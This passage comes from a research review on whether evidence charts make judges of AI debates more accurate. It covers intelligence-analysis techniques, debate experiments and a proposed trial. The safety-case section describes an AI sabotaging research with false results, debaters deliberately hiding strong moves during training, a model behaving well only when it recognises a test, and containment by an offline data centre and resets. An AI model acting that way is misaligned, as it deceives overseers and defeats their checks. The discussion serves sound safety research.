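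The Lambert chart also looked lopsided. The researchers included six decisive facts for guilt and three for innocence, and marked two of those three as doubtful. Yet a third of the magistrates thought the evidence was too weak to convict, and the appeal court agreed. The method tells users not to count facts, but some magistrates complained that the researchers had selected facts that favoured the prosecution. An acquittal based on reasonable doubt doesn't prove that Lambert was innocent, so the chart may have favoured the right conclusion, but it failed to show how much remained uncertain.

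Some of the dispute was about what makes a fact decisive. One of the six facts for guilt was that a weapon had injured the victim. The prosecution had to establish this, but the evidence was overwhelming, and several magistrates wanted to leave it off the chart because it could not help them decide who had held the weapon. A debate judge can avoid this problem by keeping agreed sub-claims on the chart and marking them as agreed, so that they don't look like points for one side.

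The wording caused more trouble. The central question was whether Lambert had been in the victim's flat, and the only direct evidence was the victim's word against his. The researchers wrote that he "may have been present", which let them bring in phone records placing him in the area. One magistrate objected that either he was present or he was not. This is a good objection because Lambert lived in the same building, so his phone would quite likely have been nearby whether or not he attacked anyone. The vaguer wording made weak evidence look relevant to guilt. The researchers expected that if they had written that he was at the scene, people would have objected that nobody knew that. That objection is easier to answer, because an entry on a chart is a claim to be tested, and doubts about it can go beside it.

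All of these complaints about Lambert came from people looking at a chart that someone else had drawn. Leclerc and colleagues concluded that the choice of decisive facts is unavoidably subjective, which makes it hard for a panel of magistrates to compare their views using charts. They were also pessimistic about routine use, since even simple cases could produce a list of more than 100 items, and French prosecutors sent 607,000 cases to a judge in 2019 without a negotiated settlement.

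### Why a mapping advocate chose written reports

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem. They have to reach a conclusion from incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence, then explain it to someone who has not seen that evidence. Their agencies recommend structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for laying out and testing reasoning.

In 2017 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched a programme called CREATE to find out whether such techniques would work better in groups. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* lists George Mason, Melbourne, Monash and Syracuse universities as the main contractors. Monash's system, BARD, had small groups build Bayesian networks together. Melbourne's was SWARM, short for Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshalling. Its leaders included Tim van Gelder, who had designed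 the university's argument-mapping course.

SWARM asked for written reports and did not require maps, despite van Gelder's background. *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* (Wright, 2020) describes how it worked. Team members signed in under anonymous animal names, such as quokka46, and saw the problem, a shared workspace and a chat window. Anyone could post a source or draft a report, and others could comment or, if invited, help to edit it. They also rated one another's reports out of 100, based on criteria such as logic, evidence and attention to alternatives. Nobody could rate their own report, and the team submitted the highest-rated one.

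The team called this technique contending analyses. Reports compete with each other, but each author can reason however they like. Authors could include diagrams or use other techniques from an online library called the Lens Kit, but they didn't have to do either.

The designers made argument maps optional for reasons of motivation. In a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *Collaborative reasoning in the age of Covid* (2020), van Gelder and two colleagues argue that people engage more when they can contribute their own thinking, work in a way that suits their expertise, and earn respect for a good draft. A compulsory map would work against the second of these, because experienced analysts would have to use an unfamiliar format. The team also listed "few constraints on users" among its design criteria. Van Gelder told GCN (2017) that the project's main aim was a well-reasoned analysis, not agreement.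 He was a leading advocate of maps and was still willing to make them optional for working professionals, though none of this amounts to a rejection of argument mapping.

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the SWARM platform with reports that analysts wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on quality of reasoning. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average SWARM report would have scored higher than about 91% of the ordinary ones.

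That figure is about twice the typical gain from a semester of argument mapping, but the two are not comparable. The mapping studies tested individual students, while this study scored finished reports. Groups on SWARM could also choose from several drafts and have colleagues criticise those drafts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the free format.

The main US standard for scoring intelligence reports rewards practices such as considering contradictory information and stating uncertainty. Wright calls it the most authoritative standard available but notes problems with its reliability and validity. A judge of an AI debate has to pick the right answer, and a score of this kind would not show whether they had, because a well-reasoned report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

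### How analysts reasoned when they could choose

SWARM kept its chat records, so researchers could see how people reason when nobody prescribes a format. *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis* (Saletta, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) studied 34 Australian intelligence analysts near the end of their training. The analysts worked in two teams of 17 for two days on a fictional bombing in Central Asia. The police were holding four suspects, and each team had to recommend whether to keep questioning, watch or release each one. The evidence included witness interviews and a laboratory report.

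The analysts tested their ideas by telling very short stories in the chat, which Saletta and colleagues call micro-narratives. One person would suggest what a suspect might have been doing and why, and others would check whether the evidence fitted or offer a different story. Two researchers who separately marked the micro-narratives in the same transcript agreed about 86% to 89% of the time. The teams seemed to combine the fragments into a larger story of the bombing, but nobody wrote it out in full.

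The analysts' use of stories fits the story model that Pennington and Hastie developed by studying mock jurors, and extends it to trained analysts who had a library of formal techniques available. Saletta and colleagues did not test whether the stories led to better recommendations. Leaving the story unwritten could be a weakness, because each team member may have had a different version in mind. A judge who reads a debate alone can also rely on an unwritten story when reaching a verdict, which is another reason to write down each side's story.

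A harder test of SWARM came in April 2020, when more than 100 Australian academics had three weeks to write a plan for recovering from the first wave of Covid-19. The steering committee, which included van Gelder, divided the work into nine topics and expected teams to form around them. According to van Gelder's section of Eight to Late, some topics attracted too few people. Late in the second week, one of the chairs called a series of video meetings to rescue the work. The teams then finished most of the drafts in a few days by emailing Word documents, partly because SWARM's editor could not track changes and partly because people under great pressure go back to familiar habits.

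The group did deliver its report, which set out side by side the strategies of eliminating the virus and controlling it at a level hospitals could manage. IARPA presents the report as an example of CREATE's achievements. The programme ended in February 2020, after the second of three planned phases. The drafting problems are more instructive than the final report for anyone designing a tool for debate judges. These academics gave up an undemanding format because it lacked one familiar function. A charting tool requires much more of its users, who would probably abandon it sooner.

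### Two techniques with a fixed structure

*An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* reports an experiment at MITRE, an American research organisation. Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues gave participants two articles of about 2,000 words each and tested whether putting the texts into Toulmin's scheme of claim, datum and warrant helped people evaluate the arguments and communicate them to others. The scheme helped with one article but not the other.

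Participants found the structures difficult to produce and drew very different ones from the same article. This is a serious problem if an organisation wants several judges to compare charts, because differences between the charts may reflect how each person divided the text rather than what they thought of the argument. Cheikes and colleagues advise caution about software based on Toulmin's scheme until experiments show that it works.

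In the evidence from intelligence analysis, this experiment comes closest to what a debate judge would do with a chart. The articles were somewhat longer than the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, and the participants had to work from someone else's text. But each article presented its own argument, with no opponent replying. A debate might be easier to structure, because each objection shows where a step is in dispute, or harder, because two debaters may divide the same question differently.

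A better-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, uses a table. The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised it to stop people from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit every explanation don't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst looks for evidence against each explanation and tentatively prefers the one with the least.

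The table comparing three explanations for the fall in flagged runs in the M debate works in much the same way. In both, the marks don't show how strongly an item favours one explanation over another. Suppose a piece of evidence would turn up 90% of the time if one explanation were true and 30% of the time if another were. An analyst could reasonably mark it as consistent with both, although it favours the first by three to one. Counting marks also brings back the problem of overlapping evidence, because a second regrade of the M runs would add a mark against the lenient-grader explanation without making the case for M any stronger.

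The technique may look sensible without improving judgment. Dhami and Careless (2021) argue that training analysts in structured techniques may not be enough to improve their work, partly because the techniques "are not evidence-based". That criticism applies to much of what intelligence agencies teach, and would apply to a course that taught evidence charts to debate judges without testing whether their verdicts improved.

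People who want to use both a table and a map also have to decide which to make first. *Argument mapping in intelligence analysis* (2024) recommends first finding the main hypotheses with an analysis of competing hypotheses or a Bayesian analysis, then drawing a separate argument tree for each. The same order suits a debate in which each side has a complete theory.

### Safety cases

Engineers have to persuade other people that a system is safe before anyone uses it. They do this with a safety case, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for some of its future AI systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

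A common way to draw a safety case uses claims, arguments and evidence. For example, an engineer might claim that an AI system cannot send data out of a building. The evidence is a test in which every attempt to do so failed, and the argument explains why the test supports the claim, perhaps because it covered every connection the building has. On an evidence chart, the claim would be a circle, the test report a square and the argument a G, which marks the general rule behind a step. So safety engineers write out the general rule, which Wigmore preferred to omit. This makes sense because most readers of a safety case can't tell from experience whether a technical test proves what the engineer says it does.

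Buhl and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for an AI system that a company has trained through debate. The system is somewhat better than people at AI research, and the danger is that it might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, where it might run for 12 hours, do one or two weeks' worth of human work and send back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

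The argument needs four claims to be true together.

| Claim | What would have to support it |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. | Evidence that neither is avoiding a strategy that would earn more reward |
| Debaters playing that well are honest in all but a small share of cases. | Rules under which obfuscated arguments don't pay, and human judgments that reward correct answers |
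| The share of errors stays small after the system goes into use. | Continued training on its new work |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm. | Limits on what the system can do, including the offline data centre and regular resets |

The first claim is the least secure. During training, a model could deliberately avoid certain moves, for example to hide a strong counterargument from people. Training can't reinforce a move that the model never makes, so the model might appear to be playing its best when it isn't. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that it wasn't avoiding better moves, though the result could be the same if the opponent was holding back.

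The second claim depends on the prover–estimator protocol, which requires arguments to be stable. Getting no answer on an unstable argument is safe, but if this happened too often, the system would be of little use.

The last two claims work together through the idea of a low-stakes setting, where the largest possible loss from a single decision, multiplied by the delay before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the system's total loss relative to an aligned system would then grow no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. Over a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on the total loss would be ten times as high, so the limit on the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth. This guarantee doesn't hold if one decision can be catastrophic, so the fourth claim depends on the data centre and the resets, and the sketch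 assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman.

Judges matter most to the second claim. If they often reward wrong answers, even excellent play will not make the debaters honest. Buhl and colleagues try to reduce this risk by excluding questions that involve value judgments and choosing a field where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases. To strengthen the claim, a charting method would have to make judges more accurate, not just make their reasons tidier.

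Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could currently make a strong case from their sketch. They suggest combining it with separate arguments from tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, so that the whole case could survive flaws in individual arguments. On a chart, each separate argument would have its own arrow to the main claim, whereas the four claims in the sketch are joined. A reviewer would still have to check that the separate arguments do not share a weakness. For example, if a system behaved well only when it recognised a test, ten behavioural tests might all give misleading results for the same reason.

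The reviewer of a safety case also lacks a debate judge's assurance of hearing the other side, because a company writes its own case and nobody is obliged to argue against it. If the company's diagram shows only claims, arguments and evidence, it may have no place for doubts, and a case with a serious hole can look as complete as a sound one. Adding Wigmore's left-hand branches would give reviewers somewhere to record their objections, and an AI critic could supply more. The results from Cheikes and colleagues are a reason to test this before relying on it, because the elements of a safety-case diagram closely resemble Toulmin's.

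### Mapping the dispute over AI risk

Some people have also tried to chart the larger argument over whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tree of the ways AI might threaten humanity. Herrington, who led the project, explains that users set their own probability for each pathway. They can then see how sensitive their overall estimate is to each assumption and compare their view with other people's.

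*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks, breaks an earlier argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith into six premises. These run from the arrival of transformative AI this century to a catastrophe caused by misaligned systems that seek power. Each premise has a probability given that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying these probabilities gives the overall risk.

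Two people can disagree widely about that product without disagreeing much about any one premise. If one person gives each of the six premises a 90% chance, the overall risk is 53%. If the other gives each 60%, it is less than 5%. No single premise explains the gap, which supports Scott Alexander's suspicion that one false fact or faulty step rarely explains a disagreement. A map can at least show the two people that their disagreement is spread across the premises.

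It can also show where further argument would be worthwhile. In a product, doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the result, so a premise's importance depends on how far people could reasonably move it. A premise at 95% can hardly rise, while one at 40% could more than double.

A chart's numbers need checking as much as its structure. The thesis chapter lists the six probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives the overall risk as about 5%. The probabilities multiply to 6.4%, so at least one figure is probably wrong. A reader who looked only at the diagram would have no reason to suspect this, though a simple program could catch it. *Argument mapping in intelligence analysis* recommends leaving numbers off argument trees because numbers on every box can mislead, depending on what the boxes contain.

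The chapter also describes a way to avoid mapping everything. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts on AI risk for a small set of questions whose answers would most change their forecasts, such as whether a particular warning sign will appear by 2030. By the researchers' measure, these questions were nine times as informative as those on ordinary forecasting platforms. Before charting anything, a debate judge could similarly write down the two or three findings that would change their mind, then look for them in the transcript.

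## Whether charts would make judges of AI debates more accurate

People who judge AI debates without charts have picked the right answer between 58% and 88% of the time. Their accuracy seems to depend heavily on the questions and on what evidence the debaters can show. These figures are the baseline for any test of charts, because a chart can only correct mistakes that judges make without one.

### How people do without charts

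The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a story, and accuracy did not improve. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), professional writers added counter-arguments. The 16 judges had five minutes per judgment and could look through the story. They were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% with only extracts from the story, a difference that could be due to chance.

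Debate began to help judges when they could not see the story. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, the advantage disappeared (78% after debates, 80% after consultancies), partly because the model kept repeating quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters chosen for their persuasiveness. Their judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help.

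Zachary Kenton and others tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in 2024. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly when the judge could see everything the debaters could. So debate seems to help most when it gives judges evidence they lack.

The next two experiments used questions about the real world, on which judges may already have a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited as judges 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Judges said whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Then they questioned either two copies of GPT-4o debating the claim or one copy arguing for an assigned side. Each session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes.

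Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are margins over consultancy. About half of the 15.2-point margin arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, and the 4.7-point margin could be due to chance. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

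The study also measured calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. On the usual version of this score, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and did worse after consultancies, scoring 0.335.

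Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror images of natural molecules. Their 507 participants each chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose by 16 points.

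The main debate group had only 92 people. After reading the debate, 19 of them switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one, a net gain of 15. The group's accuracy before the debate was also unusually low. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would probably have risen to about 50%, and 92 people guessing can easily score 58% by luck.

The study's other groups make luck a less likely explanation. Another 127 people read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before they discussed it with one another. A further 105 went from 50.5% to 54.3% before discussing the debate with two AI models. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

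The highest accuracy in the study, 65.3%, came from weighting votes by confidence. The researchers calculated it by taking 216 judges who had already given their answers and putting them into groups of three who had read the same debate, which made 72 groups. A simple majority vote in the same groups was right 62.5% of the time. Both methods require three judges for each verdict.

| Experiment | What the judge could check | Before or without debate | After consultancy | After debate |
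|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The story, for a few minutes | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Certified quotations | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Certified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, main group | Only what the debaters said | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

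These experiments provide little evidence about long transcripts, because Carro and colleagues ran debates of at most 600 words and Khan and colleagues limited theirs to 900.

Carro and colleagues' debates would also make poor charts. In the round they print, one debater says that a 1973 US ban on supersonic flights restricted a working market, and cites Concorde, even though the same debater says it didn't enter service until 1976. The other says that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Neither quotes a source, so nearly every entry on the chart would get an A, the mark for a claim supported only by a debater's word. The judge could tell from the chart how little there was to check, but not which debater was right.

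### When debate helps AI judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. A strong model answered coding and logic problems, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged the answer. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two.

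In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking and instead summarised the critic's disagreement. These differences might explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't, but with only five pairings, that explanation could easily be wrong.

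If people behave in the same way, a chart could make judges more accurate or less. Marking which claims rely on a quotation might prompt a judge to look at the quotation. But charting is a kind of summarising, and a judge who is busy deciding where an objection belongs may forget to ask whether it is true.

Elasky and colleagues also removed the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, and found no measurable change. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique. This weakens the case for charts, since one of the main uses of a chart is to track replies. The finding may not apply to people or to questions that take several exchanges to settle.

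The evidence for narrowing a dispute is more encouraging. The collaborative procedure in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions, but a judge with a chart has to narrow the dispute alone.

### Which mistakes a chart could correct

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read the debates that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts to which each cause contributed. Many had more than one cause.

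| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human debaters (Michael) | AI debaters (Khan) | Could a chart help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed or misread something in the debate | 38% | 25% | Probably |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% | Probably |
| Judge misunderstood the question | 17% | Not recorded | Perhaps, if the main claim stays in view |
| Correct debater failed to answer the other side | 21% | 26% | Partly: it shows the gap but not the missing answer |
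| Correct debater used evidence badly | 46% | 67% | No |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% | Probably not |

These figures put an upper limit on how much charts could improve accuracy in short debates. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and inattention played a part in a quarter of those. If charts had prevented all of these errors, accuracy would have risen from 88% to 91%. The same calculation for the human debates gives a rise from 84% to about 90%. Both estimates are optimistic, because some of those verdicts would have been wrong even without inattention.

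A chart might also stop judges from counting the same evidence twice or accepting a claim that has no support. Neither team recorded how often judges of debates made these mistakes. They may be rare in a 900-word debate and common in a 10,000-word one, where a debater can present the same quotation three times in different words.

The largest cause of judges' errors in both experiments was outside their control. The debater with the right answer often didn't use a quotation from the story that would have settled the question. A judge can mark evidence as "not produced" on a chart only by guessing that it exists. A judge who sees the gap could ask about it, but Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a fixed transcript.

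Charts also can't supply missing expertise. In the debate about method M, a judge can write down the rule that any leaked test task spoils the whole result and see that it is too strong. If the rule were about how a drug binds to a protein, most judges could still write it down but wouldn't know whether it was true.

False quotations could be worse with a chart than without one. A chart marks a quotation with a square, which means the judge can check it. Without software to certify quotations, a forgery gets the same square as a real one and seems just as solid unless the judge looks it up. Where software does certify quotations, there is some reason for optimism. When Khan and colleagues showed AI judges the quotations without the debaters' arguments, the judges became more accurate. A chart similarly removes most of the persuasive prose and keeps the evidence.

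Prior beliefs are harder for a chart to correct. In the main debate group in Carro and colleagues' study, 20.0% of people who began with a false belief about the general topic were right before the debate and 44.4% were right after it, so more than half were still wrong. A judge with a false belief will find the wrong claims convincing, and the chart will record those judgments.

Practice doesn't remove all such errors either. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers behind the human debates, said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions after months of weekly sessions. He asked whether people have blind spots that training can't remove, and said there was little evidence either way.

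### What ready-made maps do for readers

The nearest evidence on charts comes from people who read a map of a text someone else wrote. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (2013), Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart ran three experiments that compared argument maps with outlines, summaries and plain text. Students who read or built a map remembered more of the argument immediately afterwards. This is relevant to a judge who has to keep track of a long debate, but remembering an argument is different from knowing whether it is sound, and a map could make a bad argument as memorable as a good one.

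Comprehension can improve too, though the gains are small when the text is easy. *Structsum Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (2024) tested mind maps that an AI system had made from short texts. People answered 97.7% of questions correctly from the map and 94.3% from the text. They did no better with both than with the map alone. These figures exclude the 22% of cases in which readers said the question could not be answered. If the map sometimes left out the answer, excluding those cases would make maps look better than they were.

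The most useful comparison for designing a trial comes from a study of dietary supplement information rather than arguments. *When Text Simplification Is Not Enough* (2020) compared three formats: the original text, a graph and prose simplified by hand. Readers of the graph answered 85.7% of questions correctly and did better than readers of the original. Readers of the simplified prose answered 92.7% correctly and took about as long. If the study had compared only the graph and the original, the graph would have seemed the best choice, even though clear writing worked better.

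Critiques can also help readers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they also saw a critique written by an AI model. A critique points to a particular fault, while a chart shows the whole structure and leaves the reader to find the fault. For a judge with little time, a short list of the weakest steps might be more useful than a chart or a summary.

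*Graphionale* (2026) is closer to AI debate because it studies how people make decisions when they see an AI model's reasons as a graph. In its formative study, an AI system was instructed to convert written reasons into argument maps with arrows only for support, not opposition. That suits a single line of reasoning, but a debate judge would also need to see the objections and which of them were answered, so results from these maps would not carry over directly.

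None of these studies asked readers to choose between two skilled opponents. The MITRE experiment did ask people to evaluate arguments, and Toulmin's scheme helped them with one article but not the other. Nowak and colleagues have so far tested only how the maps in Glassbox affect the accuracy of the model's own answers.

### The missing trial

A trial of charts should randomly assign people to four groups, all judging the same debates.

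| Group | What the judges get | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The transcript alone | How people do without help |
| 2 | The transcript and a ready-made chart | Whether a chart helps |
| 3 | The transcript and a prose summary that takes as long to read as the chart | Whether the diagram adds anything to a good summary |
| 4 | The transcript, from which they draw their own chart | Whether the drawing matters |

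The chart and the summary should have the same content. If the summary left out an objection that the chart included, the trial would be comparing different content as well as different formats. An AI system that does not know the right answer could list the key points of each debate, and the organisers could produce both versions from that list. A pilot with a few dozen readers would show whether the two versions take equally long to read.

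Fixed transcripts are better than live debates for testing whether charts make judges more accurate. If judges could ask questions, each would get a different transcript, and judges with charts might do better only because they had asked better questions. That effect would be worth knowing about, but it needs a separate trial.

Group 4 needs much more time than the others, because its judges must first learn how to draw a chart, and a chart of 30 entries takes about two and a half hours at five minutes each. If they did better than people who had spent 20 minutes on the transcript, the extra time could be the reason. Some of the judges in group 1 should therefore get as much practice as group 4, but without charts, and spend as long on the debate, taking notes however they like.

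### Long debates with known errors

The trial should use debates of at least two lengths, perhaps 600 words and 6,000. The shorter length matches earlier experiments, and the longer one is enough for judges to lose track. Both versions should cover the same questions, so that a difference between them isn't due to harder topics. The longer version should add arguments, not padding, because padding would make even a simple outline look valuable.

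To find out why charts help or fail, the organisers need to know what is wrong with the losing argument. *FindTheFlaws* collects five sets of problems and expert-checked solutions. Two of the sets are particularly suitable.

The first contains 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. Experts revised most of the flawed solutions to fool non-experts, even those with time to search the internet, and recorded the first wrong step. The second contains 452 short arguments about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Two AI models each argued for both answers to every question, and at least two experts checked every sentence.

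Flaws were common in the legal arguments. Of the 254 sentences about evidence law, reviewers agreed that 104 were sound and 92 were flawed, and they disagreed about the other 58. The argument for the right answer may therefore contain false sentences too, so a judge can't assume that a side is wrong because one of its sentences is false.

Neither set consists of debates, so AI debaters would have to argue over the solutions. The organisers could then plant three errors that a chart should expose: an unanswered objection, a decisive claim with no supporting quotation, and one piece of evidence presented as three. In other debates, the only error should be one that a chart can't expose, such as a false rule of chemistry. If charts helped equally with both kinds of error, it would probably be because people with charts tried harder.

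Judges should also have to say which step of the argument is wrong. As Recchia and colleagues point out, most research on debate measures only whether the judge reached the right verdict, and a judge can reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. Each paragraph of the transcript needs a number so that judges without a chart can identify the step as easily as judges with one.

Some of the ready-made charts in the trial should contain mistakes, because a judge with a tidy chart may stop reading the transcript. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that accuracy is 58% without a chart, 68% with a sound chart and 40% with a chart that leaves out a decisive reply. Charts would then lower overall accuracy if more than about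 36% of them left out such a reply. The trial could measure the actual figures.

### How many people it would take

The sample size depends mostly on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. About 58% of judges' verdicts were right after the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, so suppose that charts raise this to 68%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). For these, the number of people in each group is

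n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.10² ≈ 362

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. The middle bracket measures how much verdicts vary by chance, and 0.10 is the difference the trial should detect. If each person judges one debate, each group therefore needs about 360 people. With 90 per group, about the size of the main debate group in the study by Carro and colleagues, a trial would have a 29% chance of detecting the same gain.

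| Accuracy without a chart | Accuracy with a chart | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 73% | about 150 |
| 58% | 68% | about 360 |
| 58% | 63% | about 1,500 |
| 88% | 91% | about 1,640 |

The last row shows the largest gain that charts could plausibly have produced in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Testing charts on debates that people already judge well would waste money.

The organisers would need 1,440 people for four groups of 360. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. At that rate, the organisers would have to recruit about 1,960. They should also report results for everyone they assigned to a group. If the people who found charts confusing gave up, the results from those who remained would make charts look better than they are.

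Each of the three comparisons with the first group could also produce a false positive by chance. A standard correction, which divides the 5% risk among the three comparisons, raises the number of people needed to about 480 per group. To show that charts help ten points more in long debates than in short ones, the trial would need roughly twice as many people in each group at each length as a simple comparison.

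Training the people who draw their own charts would take the most time. A short course takes about 16 hours per person, so training 360 people would take 5,760 hours. Having fewer people judge several debates each would reduce that total. Eight verdicts from one person give less information than eight from different people, because some people are better judges than others. If the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.1, which is a guess, 77 people judging eight debates each would give about as much information as 360 judging one each, and training them would take about 1,230 hours. The debates would have to be numerous and varied, or the result might apply only to the few that everyone judged.

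The organisers could start with the first three groups, which need no course. If ready-made charts did poorly, drawing one might still help, since the judge of the M debate worked out the effect of the shared tasks only while drawing. But having judges draw their own charts is much more expensive, and the case for charts would then depend on it.

### Results that would count against charts

The organisers should say in advance what result they would count as failure. Finding no gain in 6,000-word debates would be serious evidence against charts, provided the trial was large enough to rule out a worthwhile improvement, but the same result in 600-word debates would mean little because hardly anyone expects a gain there. In a trial with 360 people per group, a difference of two percentage points would be inconclusive, since the margin of error is about seven points either way.

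If the prose summary did as well as the chart, judges would be better off with the summary, because it needs no training or legend. The supplement study makes it quite plausible that the summary would do as well. Charts might still help whoever writes the summary find gaps before writing.

A chart could also make judges more confident without making them more accurate, as consultancy did in the study by Carro and colleagues. Suppose that judges are right 58% of the time with or without a chart, but that the chart raises their stated confidence from 60% to 80%. Their Brier score would worsen from 0.244 to 0.292. Developers who use these verdicts to train an AI system might keep only the ones that judges were confident about, so this effect would be a reason for them to avoid charts.

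Charts also take time that could go to extra judges. If three people judge independently and each has a 58% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 62% of the time. A chart that triples the time a verdict takes therefore has to raise one judge's accuracy above 62% to be more useful than two extra judges. The trios that Carro and colleagues formed reached 62.5% accuracy with a simple majority and 65.3% with weighted votes, so a chart that took that long and raised accuracy to 61% would help less than adding two judges.

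The planted errors would provide the most specific test. Charts are supposed to help people notice unanswered objections, unsupported claims and repeated evidence. If judges with charts missed these as often as judges without them, the main argument for charts would be wrong, even if the judges with charts gave slightly more accurate verdicts.
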